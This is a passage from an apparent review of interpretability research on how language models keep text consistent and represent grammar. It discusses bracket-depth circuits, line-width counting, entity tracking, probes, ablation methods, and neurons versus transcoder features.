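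The opening quotation mark can be many tokens back. If some of the head's attention goes to the words in between, the copied signal should get weaker but keep its sign, and the sign determines which closing mark is more likely. Gao and colleagues are confident that the model closes strings this way in their test prompts, but this mechanism may not be enough for a real file with dozens of strings.

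Another circuit tracks a variable's type. If a program contains `current = set()`, a later line should add to the variable with `current.add`, but if `current` is a string, that line should use `+=`. One head copies the name `current` onto the token `set()`. When the name appears again, a second head uses it to find that token and copies the type forward. Like an induction head, this mechanism keeps a fact consistent across a program without a list of its variables.

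### Judging depth by an average

The circuit that chooses between `]` and `]]` is less reliable. A head in layer 2 reads a signal that is active on every opening bracket. Its queries are close to zero, so it attends equally to all the tokens so far and computes an average:

depth signal = number of opening brackets so far / number of tokens so far

A head in layer 4 turns this average into a yes-or-no decision. By default, it attends to a "sink" that contributes nothing. Its attention moves elsewhere only when the depth signal is large enough, and the head then promotes `]]`.

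Some made-up numbers show the weakness of this method. Suppose the head promotes `]]` when the average is above 0.15.

| Text so far | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Model's choice | Correct choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | `]` | `]` |
| Short nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | `]]` | `]]` |
| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | `]` | `]]` |
| Flat list after a two-token comment with a stray bracket | 2 | 12 | 0.17 | `]]` | `]` |

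Two brackets in 40 tokens give a weaker signal than one bracket in 10, so the model treats the long nested list as flat. The stray bracket in a comment makes the model treat a flat list as nested, even though Python ignores comments.

Gao and colleagues predicted both errors from the circuit and then found them in the model. As they made nested lists longer, the depth signal shrank and the model stopped choosing `]]`. When they put the comment `# Don't get distracted: [` before a flat list, the model closed the list with two brackets. The errors on long lists occur in both the complete model and the extracted circuit, which is strong evidence that the model relies on the average. The circuit as described has no signal for closing brackets, so a finished list earlier in the program should raise the average too.

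An exact mechanism would add one for each `[`, subtract one for each `]`, and ignore comments. Transformers in general do not have to use an average instead. In *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars*, Nandakumar, Qu and colleagues (2026) construct transformers that correctly predict the next word for a class of grammars with a fixed depth of nesting, using a number of layers that grows in proportion to that depth. Their proof shows what a transformer can represent, but not what it learns in training. An average is presumably easier to learn, and it works well enough while lists are short.

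Neither error can be seen from the nearby text alone. A single closing bracket after the last item is normal Python, so a reader has to count all the brackets to see that the program is broken.

### From sparse models to ordinary ones

Gao and colleagues trained their models to be sparse, so ordinary models may handle strings and lists differently. To compare the two kinds, they trained a four-layer sparse model together with "bridges", which translate between its activations and those of an ordinary four-layer model. When they switched the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark from double to single and used a bridge to apply the change to the ordinary model, the ordinary model's probability of a single mark rose steeply. A similar edit to a signal for whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect.

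These results, which the researchers call preliminary, suggest that the ordinary model also represents the type of quotation mark, but they don't show whether it determines depth by averaging. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, so training large ones is impractical.

One problem with the search for small circuits is that it can find them even for nonsense tasks. Drori (2026), in *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the method on English sentences and mostly confirmed that sparse models have smaller circuits. But the search also found a circuit for writing "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. That circuit needed only about 30 components to get more than 95 per cent right, compared with about 10 for choosing "he" or "she".

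In another test, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names. Drori searched for circuits using only sentences in which the two names had different genders. Many of these circuits gave the wrong answer when both names had the same gender, although the complete model was right 81 per cent of the time. The circuits evidently used a shortcut that the complete model did not rely on.

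Drori blames the search procedure rather than sparse training, and suspects that setting removed components to zero made the problem worse. Gao and colleagues set them to average values instead. Their bracket circuit correctly predicted what the complete model would do on new kinds of input, a test that many of Drori's circuits failed.

More recent methods start from an ordinary model that has already finished training. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, approximate a weight matrix W as the product of two matrices that consist mostly of zeros:

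W ≈ A × B

Each column of A and the matching row of B form a unit that reads a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. The researchers choose A and B to keep the error small on activations that the model actually produces. In models as large as Qwen3.5-27B, circuits made of these units usually needed fewer connections than circuits made of transcoder features to reach the same necessity and sufficiency. The tasks included choosing pronouns and completing the documentation of a Python function, but not closing strings or lists. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) instead describes a way to make a trained model's attention sparse without increasing its pretraining loss. Researchers could now use either approach to look for the bracket average in an ordinary model.

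### Counting characters up to a line break

Many documents break their lines at a fixed width. To continue such a document, a model has to track how many characters the current line contains, although its input consists of tokens without their lengths. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. In their main example, lines can have up to 50 characters, and the current one is 42 characters long and ends with "also called". The word "tin" would still fit, but if the next word is "aluminum", the model should start a new line.

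Haiku represents the number of characters as a point on a curve in a six-dimensional part of the residual stream. Ten features each respond to a different stretch of the curve. To make the model act as if the line had c characters, the researchers replaced the activation:

patched activation = original activation − average for the true count + average for count c

This changed whether the model inserted a line break. Removing the six dimensions altogether did little harm except where the next token was a line break.

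The model compares this count with the width of earlier lines. Some attention heads use the current count as a query and the width of the previous line, stored at its line break, as a key. Their weights rotate one curve relative to the other, so the match is best when the count is slightly smaller than the width. Several heads with different offsets together estimate how many characters are left on the line. The model then compares this estimate with the length of the predicted next word.

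At every token, attention heads in Haiku's first two layers estimate the number of characters since the last line break afresh, rather than simply adding the new token's length to the previous count. In simplified form, if the line break is nine tokens back, they multiply nine by an average length of about four characters and correct the result if the tokens are unusually long or short. Five heads in the first layer give a good estimate, and heads in the second layer refine it.

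The count is therefore a state in the sense that it is one variable affecting the output, but the model rebuilds it at every token. Unlike the bracket average, it can't be diluted by the rest of the document, because the heads measure from the last line break. They can still measure from the wrong place, because some of them also attend to `@@`, which marks the start of a section in files that list changes to a program. When Gurnee and colleagues inserted `@@` into the aluminium example, the heads attended to it and the model no longer reliably predicted the line break. Most of the 180 other two-character strings they tried had only a moderate effect.

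Line width is closer to a property of the whole text than anything in the Python examples. For widths from 15 to 150 characters, Haiku had usually inferred the width by the third line. Gurnee and colleagues leave open how the model combines the evidence from several lines. It might use the longest line so far, or an average that favours recent ones.

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) reports similar representations in several open models. When the researchers wrapped web pages at 150 characters, Gemma 2 9B correctly predicted 78 per cent of the line breaks and Pythia-410m 64 per cent, but GPT-2 XL, which is much larger than Pythia-410m, predicted only 20 per cent. They suspect that the amount of formatted text in the training data matters more than model size. Their evidence that the models represent the count comes only from probes, but *The learning dynamics of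 geometric structure in transformers* provides causal evidence from a small transformer. Removing the part of that model's activations that represents the count made no difference early in training, but did more and more damage to its predictions of line breaks as the curve took shape.

### The claim that fluent text needs no global consistency

Quotation marks, variable types and line widths can all stay consistent without a component that checks the whole text. A larger claim is that fluent text never requires such a check. The best argument for this is that models are trained on human writing, most of which is already consistent. A model that copies the right cues from a text will therefore usually continue it consistently, and each new token becomes a cue for later ones. The errors also fit this account. When a stray bracket misleads the model, the code still looks normal, and the sentence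 about the nineteenth-century lady with the iPhone is perfectly grammatical. If a check of the whole text helped to produce fluent sentences, we would expect them to become less fluent when consistency fails.

The usual reply is that attention gives each prediction access to the entire context. A model doesn't need a stored summary of a story to use all of it, because it can work out the relevant facts again at each token. It can also reuse the results of earlier processing, such as the line width that Haiku stores at a line break, because the keys and values at earlier positions contain them.

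*Trajectory Dynamics in Language Model Hidden States Predict Human Processing Costs* (Barenholtz, 2026) supports this reply by measuring how GPT-2's activations change from word to word. Barenholtz fitted a straight line to the vectors of three successive words and compared its direction with the directions of later changes. Identical directions would score 1 and random ones about 0.03. In a middle layer, the score was 0.44 for the change to the next word and 0.10 for the change after that. The middle layers of two Pythia models showed the same rapid drop. Barenholtz concludes that the model recomputes from the full context at every position.

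The measurements are weak evidence for that conclusion. In GPT-2's final layer, the score was still 0.54 three words later, so the direction does not fade everywhere. More fundamentally, Barenholtz's method measures only change. If a model kept a fact in exactly the same form from one word to the next, subtracting one vector from the next would remove it. The way attention works is a better reason to expect recomputation than these trajectories are.

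The argument over global consistency often runs together three different conclusions:

- The model stores no global state. Its activations at the current position contain no summary of the whole text, only some of the information in it.
- The model rebuilds a state at every token. It works out a variable such as the character count from the context, and that variable then affects the output.
- A state persists, but other signals sometimes override it. The model has the right information even when it writes the wrong token, and strengthening that information should correct the error.

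A model that stores no summary of the text could still rebuild whatever it needs from the earlier text, so evidence against a stored summary doesn't show that the model uses only a few nearby cues.

### Keeping track of what is in each box

To follow a story or a program, a model has to remember where things are after they move. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, using short texts about seven boxes. For example, a text might say that a peach is in Box 1, and that someone then puts a watch into Box 1 and removes a jar from Box 2. It ends with "Box 1 contains the", and the model has to name the contents.

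The researchers trained two kinds of probe on the activations of CodeLlama-13B at the final "the". The first predicted which box each object was in. For objects that the text mentioned, its accuracy was less than 30 per cent, compared with about 12 per cent by chance. The second predicted only whether an object was in the box in question, and its accuracy was almost 90 per cent, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The activations contained the information needed for the answer but apparently no complete record of the boxes.

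Tang and colleagues also considered whether the model applies the changes one after another as information passes through its layers. If it did, a box's earlier contents should be readable in earlier layers than its final contents, but they were not. The model seems to collect the relevant facts in parallel once the question is clear. A simple probe could miss a record that the model stores in a more complicated form or spreads over many positions. The researchers did check the phrases that describe each change and found no readable record of the affected boxes there either.

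Path patching showed how the model finds an object that someone has put into a box. One group of attention heads links the object's position in the text to the box number. Other heads pass this position on to the end of the text, where a last group uses it to find the object and raise its score. When an object is removed, the model marks it with a tag that makes it a less likely answer, whichever box the question is about. If a text removed a jar from one box while another box also held a jar, the tag would probably suppress the right answer for the second box. Tang and colleagues used the mechanism to predict several kinds of error, confirmed that the models make them, and partly corrected them by cancelling the tag.

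Other studies describe models retrieving information rather than storing a picture of the scene. In *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026), changing the internal identifier that links a box to its contents redirected the model's attention to the corresponding object, and its answer changed to match. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) examines what such identifiers consist of. According to Tang and colleagues' summary of that paper, models combine at least three ways of linking things, in a mixture that depends on the context. Links based on position are strongest near the beginning and end of a text.

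If models retrieve facts when they need them, they should often fail by retrieving the wrong one. *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026) reports this pattern in 54 models that had to recall a value after the text had changed it several times. When the models gave a wrong value, it was nearly always one that had been correct at another point in the text. Values that appeared nowhere in the text made up less than 1 per cent of the errors. In a novel, the same kind of error could put a character who moved from Paris to Rome in chapter two back in Paris in chapter nine.

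The box experiments are good evidence that these models rebuild a local state instead of reading it from a complete record. But the texts are short and name every object and box. Tang and colleagues suspect this may be why the models didn't need to keep a record, since smaller models trained on more abstract tasks do update a state layer by layer. A reader of a novel often has to infer what has changed, and a model might handle such a text differently.

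### Preferences that change with the writing task

A text also has to keep a consistent point of view. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models have stable preferences to draw on. Five models made more than 1.2 million choices between pairs of options, such as which of two countries has cooler people. They chose either with no particular writing task or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script.

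For each model and question, the researchers compared every pair of contexts. The choices differed significantly in 37 per cent of these comparisons. The figure for Llama 3.3 70B was also 37 per cent. In that model, rephrasing the question produced significant differences in only 10 per cent of comparisons, and changing the randomness of the output did so in 5 per cent, about what chance would produce.

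A second experiment covered 50 outcomes, including saved lives, sums of money and a nuclear war. The overall ranking hardly changed between contexts (the average correlation was 0.96), but 61 per cent of the outcomes moved significantly in at least one comparison. The relative value of two outcomes also depended on the task. For a typical pair, the largest ratio between their values across the five contexts was about 2.5 times the smallest.

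These results are evidence against a single set of preferences that a model expresses in the same way everywhere. The preferences do have a stable core, since almost the same broad ranking appears in every context. The results provide little evidence about whether a single text is consistent, because Trhlik and colleagues compared separate texts. A model could take one view throughout a news article and another throughout a Reddit post. The researchers also leave open the possibility that the model has the same preferences in both cases but different expectations of what readers want.

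The study also didn't change any activations, so it can't show whether the task sets a lasting state or whether the model attends to the instructions again at each token. The closest causal evidence on staying in character comes from the persona heads that Izawa and colleagues found, but they steered those heads throughout the response.

### When a correct signal loses to others

The best evidence that models sometimes have the right information but write something else comes from another test with code. In *Failure by Interference*, Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) asked seven ordinary models, with 124 million to 7 billion parameters, to complete lines such as `print(str(str(123`, where the right answer is the single token `)))`. All the models were always right when a line needed one or two closing parentheses. Most did badly with three or four, and the GPT-2 models never got four right.

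The researchers then measured which of the four possible answers each attention head and neuron supported. Most components that did well were reliable for only one number of parentheses. One head in CodeLlama-7b was right almost 100 per cent of the time for all four numbers, but the complete model averaged 96 per cent because other components' support for wrong answers outweighed that head in some cases.

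If correct signals are present but too weak, strengthening them should help. Rai and colleagues ranked the components by reliability and multiplied the output of the most reliable ones by between 1.1 and 2. This raised some models' accuracy from 0 to about 100 per cent without harming their general ability to write code.

The evidence for an overridden signal is clearest in CodeLlama, but that model made few errors to begin with. None of the other six models had a head or neuron that was reliable for all four numbers of parentheses, so strengthening their components may have combined several partial mechanisms instead of uncovering a complete one. The test lines also differed only in the number to print and how many times `str(` appeared, so a component could get them right by recognising a familiar sequence, without being able to count in general.

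Even in CodeLlama, the experiment doesn't show that the correct signal persisted from earlier in the line. The reliable head attends mainly to the first function name that still needs a closing parenthesis, so it may compute the number of parentheses only when the model has to write them. Blocking attention from the last token to the earlier function names would test this. If the head still favoured the right number, the model must already have stored it at a position after those names.

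## What probes, attention maps and interventions can establish

A probe can detect from a model's activations whether a subject is singular or plural, an attention map can show that a head attends to the subject, and ablating that head can make the model produce the wrong verb form. These results support different claims, and much of the disagreement over grammar, planning and style is about which kind of evidence is enough.

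### Attention heads and parse trees in BERT

Early work mostly studied BERT, which Google released in 2018. BERT fills in missing words instead of writing from left to right, so its attention heads can attend to later words as well as earlier ones. In *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019), Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues found heads whose attention followed particular grammatical relations, although nobody had trained BERT to label them. For example, one head linked verbs with their direct objects, and another linked nouns with their determiners.

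A head's attention map doesn't show whether the model's output depends on that head. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) reports that Michel and colleagues removed BERT's 144 heads one at a time and found that most of the removals made little difference to its performance on several tasks. That doesn't prove those heads did nothing, because several heads can perform the same function, as the previous-token heads do, and the remaining ones may compensate for the one removed.

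Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, looked for whole parse trees. A parse tree links each word to the word it depends on, and the distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them. In "The keys to the cabinet open doors", "keys" depends on "open", "to" depends on "keys", and "cabinet" depends on "to". So "cabinet" is three links from "open", although the two words are adjacent, while "keys" is only one link away. The probe learns a matrix B that makes distances between activations match distances in the tree:

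distance in the tree between words i and j ≈ |B × (h_i − h_j)|²

Here h_i and h_j are the activations for the two words. Connecting all the words so that the total distance is as short as possible produces a tree. According to *Syntax Representation in Word Embeddings and Neural Networks* (2020), a survey, the trees from the best layer of BERT's large version had 82.5 per cent of the links in human-annotated trees, ignoring the links' direction. The figure for ELMo, an older recurrent network, was 77.0 per cent. Hewitt and Manning found no such matrix for simpler baselines, and concluded that the activations of both BERT and ELMo implicitly contain entire syntax trees.

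But the researchers trained the matrix B separately from BERT, on sentences that linguists had already parsed, and BERT may never compute anything like it. *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (2021) points out that a syntactic probe differs from an ordinary parser mainly in what researchers use it for. A high score may therefore show only that BERT's activations make good input for a parser. In the rhyme experiments, a probe can decode information from a position where patching has almost no effect.

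### Probes that judge grammar better than probability does

The usual test of grammar compares the probabilities a model assigns to the two sentences in a minimal pair. Probability is much less useful for judging a sentence on its own, because a long grammatical sentence about an unusual event can be less probable than a short ungrammatical one. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model's activations separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences more cleanly than probability does.

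The researchers took 50,000 sentences from newspapers and books and damaged a copy of each by inserting random words, deleting words or shuffling five neighbouring words. A linear probe learned to tell the originals from the damaged copies using the activations at the last token. They then tested the probe on BLiMP, whose errors are much subtler. The table gives the range of results for six models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. The first row gives the chance that a random grammatical sentence scores higher than a random ungrammatical one, and the other rows give accuracy on minimal pairs.

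| Test | Average log-probability | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| All BLiMP sentences, unpaired | 58–62% | 71–79% |
| All BLiMP minimal pairs | 75–80% | 80–88% |
| Subject–verb agreement | 79–88% | 88–97% |
| Anaphor agreement ("themselves") | 98–99% | 90–98% |
| Ellipsis | 82–89% | 71–78% |

The probe, trained only on English, also worked in six other languages. It usually matched or beat probability in those languages, except on Dutch minimal pairs, where probability did better in all four models tested. The probe did worse than probability on pairs that differ only in plausibility, such as "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle". This suggests that it responds more to grammar than to plausibility.

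Most of the gap probably arises because a sentence's probability depends on more than its grammar. A model with a perfect command of grammar would still give many grammatical sentences a low probability, because they contain rare words or describe unlikely events. Minimal pairs remove most of those differences, and the probe's advantage is smaller on them. The gap therefore does not necessarily mean that the models fail to use some of their grammar when they write.

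The probe may also be detecting surprise. It reads the activations after any error has occurred, and Wang and colleagues compared it with the average log-probability per token, on which one bad word in twenty has little effect. A probe that detected a recent sharp drop in probability could beat that average without representing grammar itself. The plausibility results are some evidence against this explanation, since "battle" is surprising too. A harder test would compare the probe with the probability of the least likely token in each sentence.

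The probe also doesn't show where in the model the judgement takes place. A version limited to about ten numbers from the residual stream still worked well, but probes limited to ten numbers chosen at random also did better than chance. To learn whether the models use the probe's direction, researchers would have to remove it during generation and count the grammatical errors that follow.

### Whether activations contain more than a model's answers show

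An October 2026 paper makes a stronger claim about facts. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, took 50 multiple-choice questions and ran each one through a model with every possible answer attached. They then computed a direction:

direction = average over questions of (activation with the right answer − mean activation with the wrong answers)

Armstrong and colleagues answered each new question by choosing the option whose activation had the largest dot product with this direction. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, this method was right 72 to 81 per cent of the time in five models with up to 8 billion parameters, while choosing the option with the highest average log-probability was right 29 to 40 per cent. On school science questions, the improvement ranged from about 10 percentage points in the smallest Llama model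 to more than 30 in a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. They conclude that the models' activations contain more information about correctness than their outputs reflect.

The comparison favours the direction, because its 50 labelled examples also show what the test counts as correct. Correct answers on TruthfulQA tend to be cautious and wrong ones confident, so a direction that detects caution would score well. Consistent with this, the directions for different tests were nearly perpendicular, and the one from science questions did 11 to 27 points worse than probability at choosing sensible sentence endings. A fairer baseline would put the same 50 examples in the model's prompt. The grammaticality probe has an advantage here, because its training labels came from scrambled text, not from the tests used to evaluate it.

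The method also failed when a model wrote its own answers. On trivia questions, the researchers had the model produce five candidates and used the direction to pick one. This gave 35.3 per cent correct, compared with 36.0 for the model's default answer. Picking a correct candidate whenever there was one would have given 46.7. Armstrong and colleagues attribute the failure to format, since they had computed the direction from short answers and the model wrote longer ones. That is plausible, but it would mean the direction depends on an answer's format as well as its truth.

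### When removing "literary" neurons raises the style score

An intervention can show that a component opposes the behaviour it accompanies. Five of the neurons in pythia-1b's agreement circuit respond to the subject's number but push towards the wrong verb form. *Atomic Literary Styling* (Enkhbayar, 2025) reports a more striking reversal for style.

Enkhbayar ran Herman Melville's story "Bartleby, the Scrivener" and an imitation by GPT-4, each about 14,000 words long, through GPT-2 Medium. Of the 32,768 neurons in the last eight layers, 27,122 had significantly different average activations on the two texts. Most of the neurons with the largest differences were more active on Melville. Some responded to short words such as "said", and others to commas between clauses.

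Enkhbayar then set neurons in one late layer to zero while the model continued three openings from the story. An automatic score combined the share of short words, the length of sentences and the number of commas. With 50 of the most distinctive neurons set to zero, the score rose from 0.793 to 0.997.

Such a reversal could arise because a neuron that responds to commas may make another comma less likely. Most of the token detectors found by Voita and colleagues similarly suppress the word they detect. A comma neuron of this kind would be a good sign of Melville's prose in a text the model reads, but would make the model less likely to write such prose.

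However, the evidence that this happened is thin. Removing one neuron lowered the score by 13.4 per cent, and removing neurons from four layers lowered it by 20.7 per cent. When Enkhbayar amplified the neurons that responded more strongly to Melville, the output also gained short words, longer sentences and commas. If both removing and amplifying such neurons can raise the components of the score, the score doesn't show what the neurons do. The paper's sample of ordinary GPT-2 output also repeats much of the second sentence of "Bartleby" almost word for word, so the model had probably memorised that sentence. A score that is better for other text than for this near-quotation doesn't measure closeness to Melville.

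The paper also gives its largest effect size as 1.4 standard deviations in one place and 3.12 in another. The experiment used one story and no human readers, and Enkhbayar acknowledges that the simple score may explain some of the paradoxical results. Because 83 per cent of the neurons distinguished the two texts, the correlation could hardly have identified the important ones. The study is a good reason to test neurons by intervention, but it is weak evidence about how GPT-2 produces literary prose.

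### Punctuation in three models

A sound result from one model may not hold in another. Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, investigated whether three small models collect information at full stops and question marks. They fine-tuned the models to answer questions such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?" All three reached at least 93 per cent accuracy.

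Researchers tested whether punctuation marks were necessary by setting the activations at those marks to zero after a given layer. To test whether the marks were sufficient, they instead set the activations at every other token to zero. In GPT-2 Small, the marks were both necessary and sufficient in five of the 12 layers. In a DeepSeek model with 1.3 billion parameters, this was true only of the first layer. In Gemma 2B, the marks were sufficient in three layers, but they were not both necessary and sufficient in any layer.

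The models also responded differently to a patching test, in which the researchers replaced the activation at the first full stop with one from a different text, then asked the model about that other text. DeepSeek's answers matched the other text about 60 per cent of the time when the patch was at layer 4, but only about 20 per cent at other layers. GPT-2's response also peaked at layer 4, while Gemma hardly responded.

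GPT-2 gave different results from the other two models, so someone who had studied it alone might have wrongly concluded that transformers in general summarise sentences at punctuation marks. Chauhan and colleagues suggest that context length or training method could explain the differences. Fine-tuning might also contribute, because the researchers updated all of GPT-2's weights but trained only small added matrices in the other two models.

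In a test of sufficiency at layer 4 of GPT-2, the model answered well when researchers removed every token except the question mark. It answered badly when they removed only the full stops, even though the question mark was still there. When they started with the question mark alone and added ordinary words back, accuracy fell as they added more. The researchers suspect that the other words dilute the signal from the question mark. If so, the question mark is sufficient only when almost all the other tokens are removed, which never happens in normal use.

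### What it means for a circuit to be sufficient

The punctuation test measures the stand-alone sufficiency of tokens instead of parameters. The sufficiency score for pythia-1b's agreement circuit comes from patching, which measures something different. The next table compares the main tests.

| Test | State of the rest of the model | What a high score shows |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate the circuit | Running normally | The behaviour depends on the circuit |
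| Patch the circuit from the other sentence in a pair | Running normally | The circuit carries the difference between the two sentences |
| Keep only the circuit | Held at average activations | The circuit works when the rest supplies only typical values |
| Keep only the circuit | Set to zero | The circuit works when the rest supplies nothing |

Arora and colleagues used average activations to evaluate their neuron circuits. If m is the average amount by which the score of the correct verb exceeds that of its rival, then

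faithfulness = (m with only the circuit running − m with everything averaged) / (m of the intact model − m with everything averaged)

If the intact model's preference is 4.0, the fully averaged model's is 0 and the circuit's is 3.6, faithfulness is 0.9. A second measure, completeness, uses the same formula but averages the circuit and leaves the rest of the model running. Despite the name, the best score is 0, which means that the rest of the model can't produce the preference without the circuit.

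The choice between zero and the average matters because each removes a different part of a component's output. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) separates that output into its average and its variation around the average. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the variation. For example, if a head adds 2.0 to the score of "is" on average and 2.5 after "The key to the cabinet", setting its output to zero removes the full 2.5, while replacing it with the average removes only the 0.5 that depends on this sentence.

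When researchers remove the components that matter most, the choice of what replaces them often makes little difference. In *Beyond Importance* (2026), the first MLP layer of GPT-2 Small ranked as the most important component for recalling facts under both removal methods, although the size of the effect differed. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) compared replacing a circuit's activations with zeros, averages and activations from a different input, and the results agreed to within seven percentage points.

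Keeping only the circuit preserved the model's prediction in 33 per cent of cases when everything else was set to zero, but in only 3 per cent when everything else was replaced with activations from another input. According to *Through the Looking Glass*, zeroing helps the circuit because it also turns off the components that work against the circuit's prediction. The correct token can even score higher than in the intact model.

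Zero ablation can also make the test harder to pass. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that researchers had to keep more components to maintain performance under zero ablation, probably because the zeros disrupt later layers. The two effects oppose each other, and which is larger presumably depends on what the circuit leaves out.

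This affects how much we can conclude from the bigram subnetworks. Chang and Bergen trained their masks with the other weights moving towards zero, so the search could have selected weights that predict bigrams only when no other weights counteract them. Their ablation result does not have this weakness.

### Neurons or learned features

Researchers also disagree about which units to test. Many prefer sparse autoencoders and transcoders because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. Arora and colleagues argue that earlier comparisons underrated neurons by using the MLP's output, the vector it adds to the residual stream, rather than the neurons' activations. The MLP applies its activation function to each neuron separately, which gives individual activations a special role that the individual numbers in the output vector lack.

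Using neuron activations instead of outputs made the circuits for verb agreement about 100 times smaller, and relevance patching closed the remaining gap between neurons and sparse-autoencoder features. Neurons also have the advantage of being parts of the model, whereas an autoencoder only approximates the model's activations. The overall result held under zero ablation too, but it covers only four simple sentence templates, and Arora and colleagues concede that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

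Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) found in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* that many transcoder features are close copies of neurons. They counted a feature as a copy if the directions it reads from and writes to both closely matched those of a single neuron. In 13 open transcoders for models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, these copies were a minority of the features but typically accounted for around half of the activity in late layers. The copies were much rarer in early layers.

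The researchers then trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting points. Each transcoder had 32,000 features. About 9,800 appeared in both, and 7,600 of those were copies of neurons. Features that change from one training run to the next may reflect the transcoder more than the model. The researchers also looked at features in Gemma 3 4B that peak at particular positions in a line of text, like the ones Gurnee and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Seven of the eight clearest features closely followed the activity of a single neuron.

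Transcoders did much better with two-word phrases, which matter most to the statistical view. For each of 1,500 phrases, the researchers chose the feature or neuron that best detected it and checked the text that activated that unit most. The text contained the phrase in 75.6 per cent of cases for transcoder features and almost never for neurons. The model may spread its response to a phrase over many neurons, and the transcoder may gather that response into one feature. Alternatively, the transcoder may have created the feature itself because the phrase was common in its training text. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure how far the original models represent such features, so the number of phrase features in a transcoder does not reliably show how many phrases a model has stored.

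Whether single neurons correspond to phrases may depend on the model. Voita and colleagues found single neurons for phrases in OPT. In Gemma 4 26B, which divides its MLPs into many specialised blocks, neurons matched the phrase in 20.1 per cent of cases. Neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features when strongly active, but harder to interpret over their full range of activity.

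Interventions make some conclusions less dependent on the dispute over whether features are natural units of the model. When Hanna and Ameisen boosted features for "accountant", the model became more likely to write "an", and that effect is real whichever side is right. The dispute matters more for their description of how one feature activates the next, because a different transcoder might divide the same computation differently.

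### What 337 studies tested

Most published research on grammar in transformers doesn't use interventions. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviews 337 studies with 3,074 individual results. Only 19 per cent used interventional methods. The rest relied on observation, such as comparing the probabilities of sentences or training probes.

Of the 147 studies that used probes, 85 per cent recovered grammatical information from the activations. Of the 140 that examined models' internal workings in other ways, sometimes along with probes, 79 per cent found clear evidence of grammatical knowledge. Graichen and colleagues conclude that transformers have learned a good deal of grammar, but that researchers still know little about how the models use it. They also warn that journals and conferences tend to favour positive results.

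Comparing probing results with models' performance supports the case against relying on probes. Models handle agreement much better than quantifiers or words like "ever" that need a negative context, yet probing studies succeeded at similar rates across different kinds of grammar. If a probe's success measured how well a model uses grammatical information, probing results should show the same differences.

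The evidence also comes mostly from BERT-type models and from English. BERT alone accounts for 30 per cent of the results, and BERT and its variants together account for 58 per cent. BERT can use the words after a verb to work out the verb's form, so its mechanisms for agreement may differ from those of a model that writes from left to right. English is the only language in 69 per cent of the studies and appears in 91 per cent. Accuracy rose by about 7 percentage points with each step up a scale of how much digital text and software a language has, so results from English probably overstate how well models do in most languages.

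The review covers work up to 31 July 2025. It includes the work on Gemma's number direction, but the pythia-1b circuit, the comparison of 67 grammatical phenomena and the grammaticality probes all came later. Its figure of 19 per cent may therefore understate how often researchers now use interventions.
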